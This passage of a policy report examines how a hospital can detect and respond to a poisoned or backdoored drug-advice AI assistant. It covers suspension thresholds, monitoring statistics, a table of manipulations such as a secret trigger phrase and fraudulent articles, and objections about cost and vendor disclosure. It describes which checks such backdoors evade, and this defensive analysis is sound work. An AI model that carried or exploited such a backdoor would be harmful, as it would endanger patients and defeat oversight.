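Patients are exposed to any remaining fault once the assistant is in use, so the hospital should decide in advance when to switch it off. It might suspend the assistant if any of the following happens:

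- The vendor changes the model without notice, or a file no longer matches its signed hash.
- On retesting, the assistant again recommends a listed dangerous combination without a warning.
- Reviewers find at least three harmful answers in a monthly random sample of 500.
- Harmful answers cluster around one drug or group of patients.
- The developer of the open model reports that someone tampered with it.

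The limit of three harmful answers follows from the claim. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a monthly sample of 500 would contain 0.5 harmful answers on average. Three or more would occur by chance in about 1.4 percent of months, so the chance of at least one false suspension a year is 16 percent. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, the rule would suspend the assistant within a month 88 percent of the time. The rule would rarely detect a backdoor that affects 1 answer in 10,000, so the hospital also needs to look for clusters and follow up individual injuries.

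Much monitoring is designed to detect changes in performance, such as when a hospital begins to treat different kinds of patients. A poisoned assistant may have been faulty since its first day, so its performance at launch is a poor baseline. The hospital should compare the assistant's answers with correct answers as well as with its past results.

Current US practice leaves much of this to the maker. The FDA says in its draft that it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared because they are similar to an existing product. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but someone first has to connect an injury with the assistant.

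#### Manipulations the evidence could miss

The table applies the assurance case to five manipulations. "Possibly" means that the result depends on the choice of questions or cases.

| Manipulation | Data origin | Hidden tests | Decision tests | Silent trial | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model file after signing | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if the hospital rechecks the hash |
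| An employee's examples favour one acceptable drug | Possibly, by comparing authors | Possibly | Possibly | Probably | Probably |
| A backdoor calls warfarin and ibuprofen safe for care-home residents | Possibly, by comparing authors | Yes, if the test includes all three details | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| False web articles make a new drug seem safe | No | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
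| A backdoor responds to a secret nonsense phrase | Possibly, by reading the examples | No | No | No | Only after someone uses the phrase |

The nonsense phrase is the hardest to find, but it is also the hardest to use against patients because someone has to get it into a patient's record or a clinician's question. It therefore suits an attack on a chosen person better than one on thousands of people. Limiting who can add text to the assistant's input would help, and an unexplained string in a record would give investigators a clue.

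The web articles pose a different problem because they may mislead the testers as well as the model. When a drug is new and attackers have published several fraudulent studies of it, an expert may write the wrong answer into the hidden test. The case should therefore exclude newly approved drugs until reviewers have checked the evidence on them.

### Objections and replies

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, and much of the advice conflicted, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Most of the objections below would apply to any demanding assessment of medical AI, but some are stronger when the purpose is to find manipulated training data.

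#### Delay withholds benefits

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules, whether too strict or too lax, could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The business federation's members include companies that would have to follow those rules, but the concern is legitimate. A good drug-advice assistant would prevent some injuries, and patients go without that benefit until regulators approve it.

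If the assistant would prevent 10 injuries a month, delaying it by three months for checks would allow 30 injuries. In the earlier illustration, a poisoned model injured 15 people a month, or 180 if nobody noticed for a year. Even if the checks caught every attack, preventing poisoning would justify the delay on its own only if the model had more than a 1 in 6 chance of being poisoned, which is higher than most people would estimate.

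This is a strong argument against a long delay solely to search for poison. However, hidden tests, decision tests and a silent trial also find ordinary errors, which are far more common. The extra work of looking for manipulation is mainly choosing different questions and keeping better records. A hospital can also shorten the delay by running the silent trial while the tester prepares the other tests.

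The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release covers only one version and can bankrupt a small company. The trade makes sense for errors that are frequent and easy to recognise. It is riskier for backdoors, because monitoring may not detect one until it has harmed patients, and may miss it even then. A reasonable compromise would be to release the assistant first to a few closely monitored hospitals, similar to the staged authorisation proposed in Britain.

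#### Small hospitals cannot pay

A rural hospital with one pharmacist cannot write thousands of secret questions or run a backdoor scanner. It shouldn't have to, because most of the evidence is about the product and is the same for every buyer. If an independent test cost $500,000 (an invented figure) and 200 hospitals split the cost, each would pay $2,500. The FDA is also considering common benchmarks, which would make results easier to compare.

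Some work has to be local because patients and record systems differ between hospitals. Reading 500 answers a month would take about 17 hours, which is a lot for a small pharmacy. Several small hospitals could pool their samples or require the vendor to pay for an outside reviewer. If nobody will do the work, the hospital could restrict the assistant further or not buy it.

#### Vendors will not disclose their data

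Many assistants depend on another company's model, and that company may refuse to describe the training data. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a possible solution in which the model's developer would give the FDA a confidential master file with details such as the model's architecture and the origin of its training data. Vendors could refer to the file in their own applications to the FDA without seeing it.

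The proposal has several weaknesses. It would be voluntary, and Innolitics reports that the FDA acknowledges developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that a file would not constitute approval of the model, so each vendor would still have to show that its own product was safe. The proposal would also not help hospitals that buy exempt products, because the FDA would not review those products.

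Hidden tests and silent trials don't depend on disclosure by the vendor, so an assurance case for a secretive vendor is weaker but still possible. A hospital could accept such a vendor for low-risk tasks and require more testing, or narrower use, for drug advice.

#### Testing bodies may depend on the industry

A tester who needs repeat business from vendors has a reason not to fail their products. European notified bodies charge the manufacturers whose products they assess, and the Coalition for Health AI has technology companies among its members. Hospitals would be right to ask who pays for a test and who chooses the tester, although these fees and memberships don't show that anyone has distorted a result.

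According to Innolitics, the FDA suggests that the experts who judge a product's answers should be independent of both the vendor and the developer of the underlying model. The same would apply to a language model used as a judge. Even an independently owned model could have learned the same false information as the model it judges, so human experts should check some of its verdicts, especially on dangerous drug combinations.

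Public funding and random assignment of testers would reduce the commercial pressure. In Britain, a health bill would allow a future licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on outside bodies, according to Arnold & Porter. A regulator could also check the testers by occasionally sending them a model with a known backdoor. If a tester repeatedly passed such models, the regulator would have direct evidence that it was incompetent or too lenient.

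#### An updated model is not the one tested

Language models change often, and the company that changes them may have no contract with the hospital. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options the FDA is considering, which range from keeping a record of a change to requiring approval before it takes effect. One option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the regulator approves certain future changes in advance. The British commission also recommends wider use of such plans.

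Under such a plan, a vendor might obtain advance approval to retrain its assistant every month on feedback from clinicians, which would give the insider in scenario A2 the opportunity to poison it. The plan should therefore specify who may contribute data and which hidden tests the vendor must repeat, as well as the kind of change allowed.

If a model is stored on the hospital's computers, the hospital can detect a changed file by checking whether its hash is different. With an online service, the hospital would need a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of updates. Innolitics has proposed repeating a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes, which would reveal a change in ordinary behaviour but probably not a new backdoor.

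Retesting everything after each small correction would be wasteful and could delay urgent fixes. If the vendor changes only the screen layout, the evidence about the model still applies, although clinicians may use the answers differently. If the vendor changes the model's weights, the hospital should treat the old results as evidence about a different version. It can run both versions on recent questions, examine the answers that differ, and keep using the old version until the new one passes. If the old version has a known dangerous fault, the hospital should switch the assistant off while it tests the replacement.
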